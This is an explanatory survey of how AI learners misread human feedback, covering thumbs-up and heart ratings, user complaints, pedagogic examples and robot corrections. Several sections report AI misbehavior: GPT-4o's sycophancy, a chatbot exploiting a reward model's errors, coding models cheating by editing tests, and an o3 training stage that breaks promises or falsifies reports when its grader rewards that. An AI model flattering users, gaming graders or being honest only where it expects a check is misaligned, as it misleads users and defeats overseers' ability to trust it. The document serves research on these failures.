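The same question arises for chat assistants. Developers usually have people compare single replies, then train the assistant to give the reply with the highest score, ignoring the rest of the conversation. This makes sense if the score is an advantage, because the people comparing the replies have already considered where each would lead. A clarifying question, for instance, may be the better reply even though it gives the user nothing yet. If the score is a reward, there is no obvious reason to ignore later rewards. Knox and colleagues point out that the code is the same under either interpretation. The difference would matter if a developer added up the scores over a whole conversation, since a positive constant in every score would then reward the assistant for keeping the user talking.

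### What a thumbs-up can mean

Companies usually collect such comparisons from people who follow written guidelines. Ordinary users of chat assistants also rate replies, but without guidelines and usually without a second reply to compare. The learner receives the same thumbs-up whether the user gave it because the answer was correct, because it was flattering, out of relief that the fourth attempt finally worked, or as thanks for the whole conversation.

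On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

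The tests before the release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and the results seemed good on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. But if a learner treats "I liked this" as "this was a good answer", a test that counts likes will record the mistake as an improvement. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results from users.

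The learner may have read some of these ratings correctly. A user who rewards flattery may want more of it, and the conflict is then with OpenAI's aims or with what the same user would want a month later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), leans toward a conflict with what users would want later. It acknowledges that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

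### Training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that shows more directly what happens when a company optimizes for users' ratings. The rating was the heart that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

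Users give a heart to only about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts from a million messages, a tenth of which had received one. The rest counted as negative examples, although their readers had mostly not reacted at all. The model predicted users' behavior very well, and across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

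Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from about 1.0 to 1.28 hearts per thousand messages. Both heart-trained chatbots became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply.

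A chatbot trained on heart reactions produced farewells because it misread the hearts. People often give a heart as a closing gesture, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. A heart on the last message probably means that the user enjoyed the conversation, but the chatbot learned to treat it as approval of the goodbye. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

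The heart predictor also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom react warmly to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter unsafe examples out of its training data, but this reduced the bias only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. The predictor was also poor at telling factual from non-factual replies, even though people give hearts to answers they believe are correct.

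Comparisons by paid annotators can lead to a similar failure if a learner optimizes for them too hard. In the twelfth version of the chatbot in *CharacterFlywheel*, a reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time, a higher rate than for any successful version. A second reward model, trained on internal test conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the share of people using the chatbot hardly changed, and use among active users fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit one reward model's errors. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two models' win rates, as a warning.

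### Learning from users' replies

A user who writes "Could you label the y-axis in this plot?" gives the learner more information than a thumbs-down would. Such replies are also common. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled 109 real conversations by hand and found that over half of users' later messages contained feedback on the previous answer, most of it negative.

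A program first has to recognize the feedback. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

In conversations from a site where people test chatbots against each other, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. Many were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users praised the model for complying. A learner that reinforces every praised answer would learn to comply with such requests.

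Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They took requests where users had complained about the answer, had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, and trained smaller models on those. In one version they gave GPT-4o-mini only the original request, and in the other they also included the first answer and the complaint. The table gives results for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, using everyday conversations from the WildChat collection. MT-Bench consists of short questions written by researchers, and WildBench consists of longer, more detailed requests from real users.

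| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Praised answers made more likely, criticized ones less likely | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best result on MT-Bench's short questions and the worst on WildBench's detailed requests. Across the four pairings of two small models with two sets of conversations, using the content of the complaint helped in three on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench.

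One possible reason is that the complaint often adds a wish that wasn't in the original request. If someone asks for a plot and later asks for a label on the y-axis, the new answer includes the label from the start. The small model is trained on only the request and the improved answer, so it may learn to add things nobody asked for. This could help with vague questions but hurt when the instructions are already complete. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation and a simpler one, that this kind of targeted training helps only with easy tasks. A separate test, in which a reward model compared the two kinds of new answer, is consistent with the first explanation. Answers written using the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, but only 19% when it was given just the original request.

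Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the complaint without writing a new answer. The language model rereads its own answer twice, once with only the conversation so far and once with the user's next message added as a hint. For each word, or part of a word, the training signal is

A = log [ P(word | conversation, next message) / P(word | conversation) ]

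In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. If the probability of the extra words drops from 0.5 to 0.05 once the model has seen the complaint, A is −2.3 and training makes those words less likely. The word "YES" can stay as likely as before or become more likely. The designer doesn't have to write a rule for interpreting complaints, because the method relies on the model's existing ability to respond to them.

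The researchers trained on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved on all five benchmarks, for example from 83.9 to 85.0 on following instructions and from 14.0 to 15.5 on hard problems, mostly in mathematics and coding. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on a general test of chat quality but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard problems. A model that is worse at interpreting complaints probably gives itself a less reliable training signal.

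Trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved slightly in chat quality and instruction following, but its score on the hard problems fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Many messages in such conversations aren't feedback. In the examples Kleine Buening and colleagues examined, a change of subject, such as a sudden question about 27 × 4, produced almost no training signal, which may explain why the random conversations did so little damage. The method has no similar protection against a user who wants something harmful. Someone who keeps asking for evasive or unsafe answers gives feedback as clear as anyone else's, and the model can learn from it.

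Developers of assistants that carry out tasks can combine users' replies with a check on whether the task succeeded. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses the next message from a simulated user to judge the preceding stretch of work. This improved the average result over nine kinds of task for both model sizes tested. Most of the gain came from telecom support, where users' replies contain a lot of feedback, and results on some other kinds of task got worse.

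### When the learner pursues the grade

Even a training signal that matches what the teacher meant can produce a learner with the wrong goal. Suppose a grading program gives a model high marks exactly when it does what its developers want. The model could learn to do what the developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Both policies earn the same marks, so training doesn't favor the first over the second. They lead to different behavior only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

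Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, created such a disagreement artificially. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if certain facts about the grader were true. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards would be a poor test, because a capable model may suspect a trick.

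Teaching the model only about the grader wouldn't be enough either. If documents describe a grader that prefers one style of code and the model adopts it, the model may have concluded that users like that style too. So the documents also gave another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, the opposite preference. The researchers trained two copies of each model, with the preferences swapped in the second, and measured

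grader gap = rate of style f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader doesn't

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader's preferences and negative if it follows the other party's. A model with a general preference for style f uses it in both copies, so that preference cancels out. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how any model behaved, so they contained no behavior to imitate.

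The researchers applied this to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew from the early to the late stages, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Gaps between pairs of these other parties changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, adds that the growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

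A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using that tool. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
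|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing. It broke the promise much less often after learning that the grader rewards honesty. The model was honest in that it kept the promise, but its honesty depended on what the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

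The measurement also worked reasonably well on models with known goals. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, although the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points.

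The evidence that the gap widened during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents might also change a model in ways the researchers didn't intend. But they trained the early and late models on the same documents, so a bias in how the documents portray the grader can't easily explain why the gap widened.

More feedback of the same kind may not remove reward-seeking. If developers penalize a reward-seeking model for breaking promises, it can learn that the grader now checks for broken promises. It will then keep its promises wherever it expects a check, which will look to the developers like the improvement they wanted.

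## Examples chosen in order to teach

People who compare clips or rate replies usually judge material that someone else chose. A teacher who gives examples or demonstrates a task chooses what to show, and a learner can draw conclusions from that choice. A literal teacher gives any true example or simply does the task, while a pedagogic teacher picks examples for what the learner will infer from them. A literal learner assumes its teacher is literal, a pedagogic learner assumes its teacher is pedagogic, and either can misread a teacher of the other kind.

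### What three numbers can mean

Suppose a teacher gives 10, 20 and 30 as examples of a concept, and the learner is considering only two concepts, "multiples of 10 up to 100" and "even numbers up to 100". The examples fit both, so a learner that assumes only that the examples are true has no reason to prefer either.

A learner that assumes the teacher drew the examples at random from the concept has a strong preference. Each number has a probability of 1/10 if the concept is multiples of 10, and 1/50 if it is even numbers. If both concepts seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds in favor of multiples of 10 are

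(1/10)³ / (1/50)³ = 125 to 1

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* describes the size principle, by which each example that fits both a smaller and a larger concept makes the smaller one more likely relative to the larger. He gave eight people examples such as 60, 80, 10 and 30, and they accepted the other multiples of ten and rejected nearly everything else. A model that assumed the examples were drawn at random from the concept accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a model that assumed only that the examples belonged to it.

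A later analysis, Bazigaran and Sohn's *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), casts some doubt on this. A model that assumed only that the examples were true matched people's answers to 255 sets of numbers about as well as the full model did. That model was the worst match for o1-mini, an older OpenAI language model, whose answers were closest to those of a learner that always picks the narrowest concept that fits. Given a single number, o1-mini seldom accepted any others, so a teacher who gave it one example would have taught it very little.

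### Choosing for the learner

Neither assumption describes a teacher who picks examples to be helpful. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, define this teacher and the matching learner through each other:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

Here h is a concept and d is a set of examples. In the first line, the teacher favors examples that would lead the learner to the right concept, and α sets how strongly. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random among the true examples, and when it is very high, the teacher picks only the most helpful ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1. The second line is Bayes' rule, with the helpful teacher as the teacher model.

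Each line depends on the result of the other, so the calculation alternates between them. One can start with a teacher who picks examples at random, work out what a learner would infer from each set of examples, then work out which set a helpful teacher would choose for that learner, and repeat these two steps until the answers stop changing. Different starting points can lead to different answers.

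One step is enough to change the number example. A learner that assumes random draws gives "even numbers" a probability of only 1/126 after any three multiples of 10. If the three even numbers include one like 14, the probability is 1. So a helpful teacher with even numbers in mind is 126 times less likely to give 10, 20 and 30 than to give, say, 10, 14 and 30. There are 125,000 ways to list three even numbers, counting order and repeats, and 1,000 of them use only multiples of 10. The probability that this teacher gives 10, 20 and 30 is therefore

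(1/126) / (124,000 + 1,000/126) = 1/15,625,000

A teacher with multiples of 10 in mind gives these three examples with probability 1/1,000. The odds in favor of multiples of 10 are now 15,625 to 1, and the learner is as confident after three examples as one that assumes random draws would be after six. A second step raises the odds to nearly two million to 1.

| What the learner assumes about 10, 20 and 30 | Odds for "multiples of 10" over "even numbers" |
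|---|---|
| They are true | 1 to 1 |
| The teacher drew them at random from the concept | 125 to 1 |
| The teacher chose them to help a learner that assumes random draws | 15,625 to 1 |

Now suppose the teacher had even numbers in mind and read three prices off a menu. The examples still fit the concept, but the pedagogic learner is almost certain of the wrong one. One more example, such as 14, would correct it immediately. But if every price on the menu is a multiple of 10, more prices will make the learner more certain of its mistake.

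A designer can limit the damage by having the learner allow for a teacher like this. Suppose the learner assumes a 10% chance that the teacher had only the ten multiples of 10 at hand and picked three at random, regardless of the concept. The odds then drop from 15,625:1 to about 10:1.

People choose helpful examples in simple tasks. Shafto and colleagues showed 18 students a rectangle on a screen and asked them to teach its position by clicking on points, which the program marked as inside or outside. After adjustment for area, 87% of the points inside were near the corners, and 97% of those outside were in the band closest to the edge. A literal learner needs six well-placed points to be certain of the rectangle, the kind of optimal teaching set that Goldman and Kearns studied. A pedagogic learner can make a good guess from two, because it assumes they mark opposite corners. But if a teacher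 clicks on two points near the middle of a large rectangle, the same learner will infer a small one.

Shafto and colleagues also induced a misreading of this kind in people. They showed 84 people three lines as examples of a category defined by length. Earlier participants had picked some sets of lines to teach the category, and the researchers had picked the others at random. The researchers then told people, truthfully or not, how the lines had been chosen. People drew the narrowest conclusions about which lengths belonged when they saw random examples but believed a teacher had chosen them.

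A teacher's omissions can also mislead a pedagogic learner. Shafto and colleagues describe related work in which preschool children explored less after a knowledgeable teacher's demonstration, apparently because they assumed the teacher would have shown them anything else worth finding.

### Showing and doing

Demonstrations can also be literal or pedagogic. Someone cooking chicken for dinner washes their hands after touching the raw meat, but someone teaching a beginner may deliberately wash them where the beginner can see. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) give this example in *Showing versus Doing*, which tests whether people demonstrate differently when they want someone to learn.

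In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers paid one group for reaching the right goal, and told the other group that their pay would depend on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. A person heading for the goal at the upper right could go right and then up, or up and then right. Both routes are equally efficient, but going right first also fits the goal at the lower right. For the two goals where one route was clearer, the group told about a partner took that route in an average of 1.82 of three attempts, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

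The second experiment used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each color was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and people knew which was which. People in the showing group also knew that someone else would watch them and then have to cross a different grid.

People doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while people showing it made detours across several safe colors and stayed on colored tiles when they could have used plain ones. They also walked back and forth between safe colors, returning to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. These extra steps showed the observer which colors were safe. They carried no penalty, and the two groups earned about the same number of points. People might add fewer such steps if each one took real effort.

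Ho and colleagues then gave the demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which infers rewards from behavior and assumes that the person is simply doing the task. Its estimates were closer to the true rewards when it learned from showing than from doing, so a literal learner can benefit from a pedagogic teacher. However, the researchers had let it assign a positive reward only to the goal tile. Without this restriction, it might have inferred that a person pacing between orange and purple tiles found those tiles rewarding. A learner that copies demonstrations step by step would have learned to pace.

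Ho, Cushman and colleagues point out that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations can carry meaning once the actor and observer both understand that the action is meant to convey something. A robot that lacks this understanding may treat a deliberate pause as part of the task.

### Which mismatch is worse

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that it is risky to build learners that expect people to teach pedagogically, even if people do teach that way. In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to learn, by watching a person walk, whether walking on the grass is allowed too. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

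If the person takes the pavement, a literal robot that thought grass was equally likely to be allowed or forbidden now gives a probability of 2/3 that it is forbidden. A pedagogic robot is certain that it is, because a pedagogic person would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. A literal robot therefore learns less than it could from a pedagogic person, while a pedagogic robot can become certain of something false if the person is literal.

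Milli and Dragan prove that this second mismatch is never the better one. Let U(person, robot) be the payoff that a person and a robot share. The four pairings then rank as follows:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

By definition, a pedagogic robot gives the best possible response to a pedagogic person, so a literal robot can't do better with that person. A pedagogic person adapts to a literal robot and so does at least as well with it as a literal person would. A literal robot gives the best possible response to a literal person, so a pedagogic robot can't improve on it. The proof holds for any task in which the person and the robot share an aim, though it assumes that people's attempts to teach don't make a literal robot do worse.

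Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' experiment with colored tiles. The robots had to work out which of eight combinations of safe and dangerous colors was correct. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did worse with people just doing the task than the literal robot did with people trying to teach it. Surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people trying to teach, although this difference was not statistically significant.

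The pedagogic robot did better than the literal one when simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was that people didn't follow it. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those showing it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% were pedagogic and the rest literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%. That was still better than the literal robot, so the mixture explains only part of the result. Real people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers hadn't identified.

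A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behavior predicted people's moves much better, but using it didn't make the pedagogic robot more accurate. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behavior better and still be worse for inferring what people want. In their example, people with one of two goals take nine actions. Six of the actions fit only one goal, so either of two models would infer the goal correctly from them. The first model gives the nine actions four times the probability that the second does, because it better predicts those six. On the three ambiguous actions it does worse, giving the true goals a combined probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the second model. So allowing for a teacher who reads numbers off a menu may make a learner less overconfident, but it doesn't guarantee better guesses.

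### The case for pedagogic learners

A literal learner also wastes information. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people taught regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, by giving strings that did or didn't match. The helpful examples came in clusters, and their order mattered. A learner that treats every example as a separate random draw ignores this structure, even though using it can make learning much easier. The study shows how to add pedagogical reasoning to an existing learning algorithm.

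Milli and Dragan's ranking also doesn't settle which robot to build. It compares a literal robot used by one kind of person with a pedagogic robot used by another, but a designer must choose a robot without knowing who will use it. The ranking supports choosing the literal robot if the designer wants the best worst-case result. For the best average result, the designer also needs to know how much worse each robot does with the wrong kind of person and how common each kind is.

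*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) defends pedagogic robots with an example in which a person and a robot build a shape together. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds one block, then the robot adds another. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the person puts a block at the side. A literal person who wants A always does this, and one who wants B does it half the time. If the robot's initial probability for A was b, a literal robot raises it to

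2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, this raises the probability of A to only 1/3, so the robot still expects B and puts the last block on top. Starting on top wouldn't help the person, because that rules out A. Whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants A can't get it.

The pedagogic robot predicts that someone who wants B will put the first block on top, since a block at the side would fit both A and B. So it interprets a block at the side as meaning A, however unlikely A seemed at first. Starting on top has no disadvantage for someone who wants B, because both first moves are equally good for building it.

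If one person in five wants A and the robot knows this, the pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogic person | 80% | 100% |

These figures are consistent with Milli and Dragan's ranking, but they don't show that the literal robot is better overall. The pedagogic robot scores 20 points higher than the literal robot with a pedagogic person and 20 points lower with a literal person, so it does better on average if more than half of people are pedagogic.

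The evidence for such robots is still mostly theoretical. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer proofs and simulations, not tests with people. Their main proof covers only tasks in which every goal has its own signal and people lose nothing by sending it. It also assumes that people always choose the better move, however small the advantage. Chuang and colleagues object more generally to models of pedagogy, arguing that people don't teach or learn like ideal Bayesian reasoners.

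Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's main argument is that a pedagogic robot gives a person more control because it responds more to what the person does, even if its model of that person is wrong. With the pedagogic robot, a literal person who wants B gets the wrong shape half the time, but can fix this by learning to put the first block on top. With the literal robot, a person who wants A can't learn any way to get it.

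## Missing concepts and corrections applied too widely

A learner can misread feedback even when it has a fully accurate model of how its teacher gives feedback. It may lack the concept the teacher has in mind and explain the feedback with one it does have. Or it may have the right concept but apply the feedback to situations the teacher wasn't talking about.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a missing concept. A person pushes a robot arm away because they want it to stay farther from them, but the robot tracks its distance from the table and not from people. If the push also moves the arm closer to the table, the robot may conclude that the person wanted it closer to the table.

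### Goals the learner can't see

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) measures how much harm such a gap can do. The measure, called "teaching risk", depends only on what the teacher wants and what the learner can observe, so demonstrations don't change it. It differs from the TeachingRisk in the general formula, which is the error of the taught learner.

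They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w whose squares add up to 1. The learner doesn't observe the features φ themselves, only Aφ, where A is a matrix. In the simplest case, A keeps some features and drops the rest. The teaching risk is

ρ(A; w) = the largest value of w · v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

Here v is a feature change that the learner can't detect, and w · v is how much that change matters to the teacher. The risk is 0 if the learner can observe everything that matters and 1 if it can observe none of it.

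Suppose a teacher wants a robot vacuum cleaner to be fast and quiet, and gives speed a weight of 0.6 and low noise a weight of 0.8. The robot can measure its speed but has no microphone, so it can't detect changes in noise and the risk is 0.8. If it could measure noise but not speed, the risk would be 0.6.

The risk limits how much worse the learner can do than its teacher. If the learner matches the teacher on everything it can observe, the gap in true reward is at most

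ρ · (distance between the teacher's and the learner's feature totals)

If the robot cleans as fast as the teacher showed it but scores 3 points worse on noise, it loses 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, exactly the limit. For a learner that matches the teacher only approximately, Haug and colleagues prove that the gap is less than

ε / σ + ρ · D

where ε is a limit on the mismatch in what the learner observes, σ is how strongly A registers the changes it can detect, and D is the largest distance possible between the feature totals of two policies. With ε at 0.1, σ at 1 and D at 5, the limit for the vacuum cleaner is 0.1 + 4 = 4.1. Better imitation could remove only the 0.1.

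The number of features a learner can measure is a poor guide to this risk. Suppose the robot's only sensor measures the sum of speed and quietness. The robot can't detect a trade of one for the other, but such a trade matters little to this teacher, so the risk is (0.8 − 0.6)/√2, or about 0.14. This sensor is therefore safer here than one that measures speed exactly.

Haug and colleagues also show that a perfect demonstration can be the wrong one to give. In their example, five cells in a row are worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. An ideal performer goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the two best cells, which looks the same to the learner as alternating between the two worst. A teacher who alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right earns less, but a learner that copies this can do no worse than alternate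 between the middle cell and the one to its left.

The teacher can also lower the risk by giving the learner a new feature, for example by installing a sensor. In simulations on grids with 100 features, adding the available feature that most reduced the risk worked better than adding features at random, and almost as well as simulating the learner with every candidate feature, which took far longer. Learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high, so the bound is cautious. But the simulated teacher knew the true weights and exactly what the learner could observe, and few non-experts would know either.

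### When a correction doesn't make sense

Under a technical assumption, Haug and colleagues prove that whenever the risk is above zero, the teacher's best behavior looks less than ideal under every goal the learner can represent. For example, if a person slows the vacuum cleaner down to keep it quiet, a robot that measures only speed will see that person as bad at going fast.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use this as a warning sign. They start from a common teacher model:

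P(demonstration | θ, β) ∝ e^(−β · cost of the demonstration under goal θ)

At β = 0, the person acts at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably they pursue the goal. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it together with the goal. If the estimate is low for every goal the robot can represent, none of those goals explains what the person did.

For pushes, the robot needs an answer while it is still moving, so it uses a shortcut. It works out the smallest push, u*, that would have changed its known features as much as the actual push, u, and estimates

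β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much the person is assumed to mind the effort. If k = 7, λ = 1 and the push has a squared size of 10, then β is 3.5 when the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of 9, and about 0.4 when it has a squared size of 1. For example, a mostly sideways push that lowers a cup slightly is an inefficient way to bring it closer to the table, so the person probably wanted something else.

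The robot then updates its goal by

new θ = θ − α · p · (features after the push − features before)

where α is the learning rate and p is the estimated probability that a feature it has explains the push. Earlier methods in effect set p to 1 and learned fully from every push. To convert β into p, the researchers used recorded pushes for which they knew what people had been trying to correct.

In one set of tests, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

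| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal, with high confidence for 10 of the 12 people |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear goal, with low confidence |
| The same, from another starting position | No | For some people, a confident wrong answer: avoid the laptop |
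| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, but right from all 12 together |

The wrong answer about the laptop arose because some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The method can't detect a missing feature if a feature it has explains the behavior just as well.

The unclear result for the table had a different cause. The robot's feature added up the distance from the table at every point on the path, so the ideal was to drop the cup to table height at once and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which is smoother and more natural, so by this measure they looked careless even though they were doing what they had been asked to do.

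Bobu and colleagues then had another 12 people correct the robot by pushing it as it worked. The robot carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. They tested each fault in two tasks, and the robot had the relevant feature in only one of them. When it lacked the feature, estimating β kept its behavior significantly closer to the target than learning fully from every push did. The two methods performed about equally well when it had the feature.

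People also reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they didn't find the robot significantly better at understanding them or completing the task. That is unsurprising, since discounting a push only keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, and a robot with no concept of a tilted cup will still tilt it.

### Missing feature or careless teacher?

A low β can mean that the robot lacks a feature, that the teacher was careless, or that the robot's model of how people push is wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't always separate these causes. The robot in the 2020 study learns less from the push, which suits a careless teacher. The robot in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) instead asks the person to teach it a new feature whenever β falls below a threshold. It uses a technique from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*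 (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), in which the person guides the arm from places where the feature is strong, such as directly above a laptop, to places where it is weak.

If the robot discounts a correction that depends on a concept it lacks, the teacher has to keep making the same correction. If it asks for a new feature when the teacher was only careless, it wastes their time and may learn a feature that doesn't match anything they care about.

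Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add another possible cause. A robot may have learned to avoid a laptop in one position but fail to recognize the same concern after the laptop moves. Their robot checks whether an existing feature would explain the push if it had happened where the laptop used to be. In a simulated example with a laptop and a vase, it correctly matched the push to the laptop. Without this check, the robot could learn another laptop feature each time someone moved the laptop. Lourenço and colleagues leave open how to tell a missing feature from a wrong model of the teacher.

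Repeated feedback can rule out some kinds of carelessness. Suppose a teacher's path differs from the robot's predicted path by about 10 centimeters on each attempt. If the differences are random, their average over 25 attempts will typically be about 2 centimeters. If the teacher is steering around something the robot has no concept of, the average will still be about 10. However, a teacher with a consistent but mistaken belief, such as the owner who thinks the back door is locked, produces the same pattern as a missing feature.

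Giving the robot more features from the start would leave fewer gaps but make the remaining ones harder to notice. As Bobu and colleagues point out, the more goals a robot can represent, the more likely one of them is to fit a given correction by accident. The robot then needs more varied feedback to find out that no goal fits all of it.

Even a robot that has every relevant feature may be unable to tell whether its teacher is indifferent or inattentive. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so its distance from a laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. Their model gives each feature its own attention level, βᵢ:

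P(demonstration) ∝ e^(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ)

Only the product of attention and weight affects what the person does. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0) and someone who cares but isn't paying attention to it (βᵢ = 0) therefore produce the same demonstrations on average, and the robot can't tell which person it has, however many demonstrations it sees.

Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary unusually widely, names the one it is unsure about, and asks people for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. They tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the quality of what it learned rose by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality fell by 0.018 when the robot just asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned so far.

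The gain was small, and the conditions were favorable because the robot always named the right feature and the researchers had told participants that all four features mattered. The study therefore supports naming a feature to direct people's attention, but it didn't test whether a robot can tell a teacher who overlooks a feature from one who doesn't care about it.

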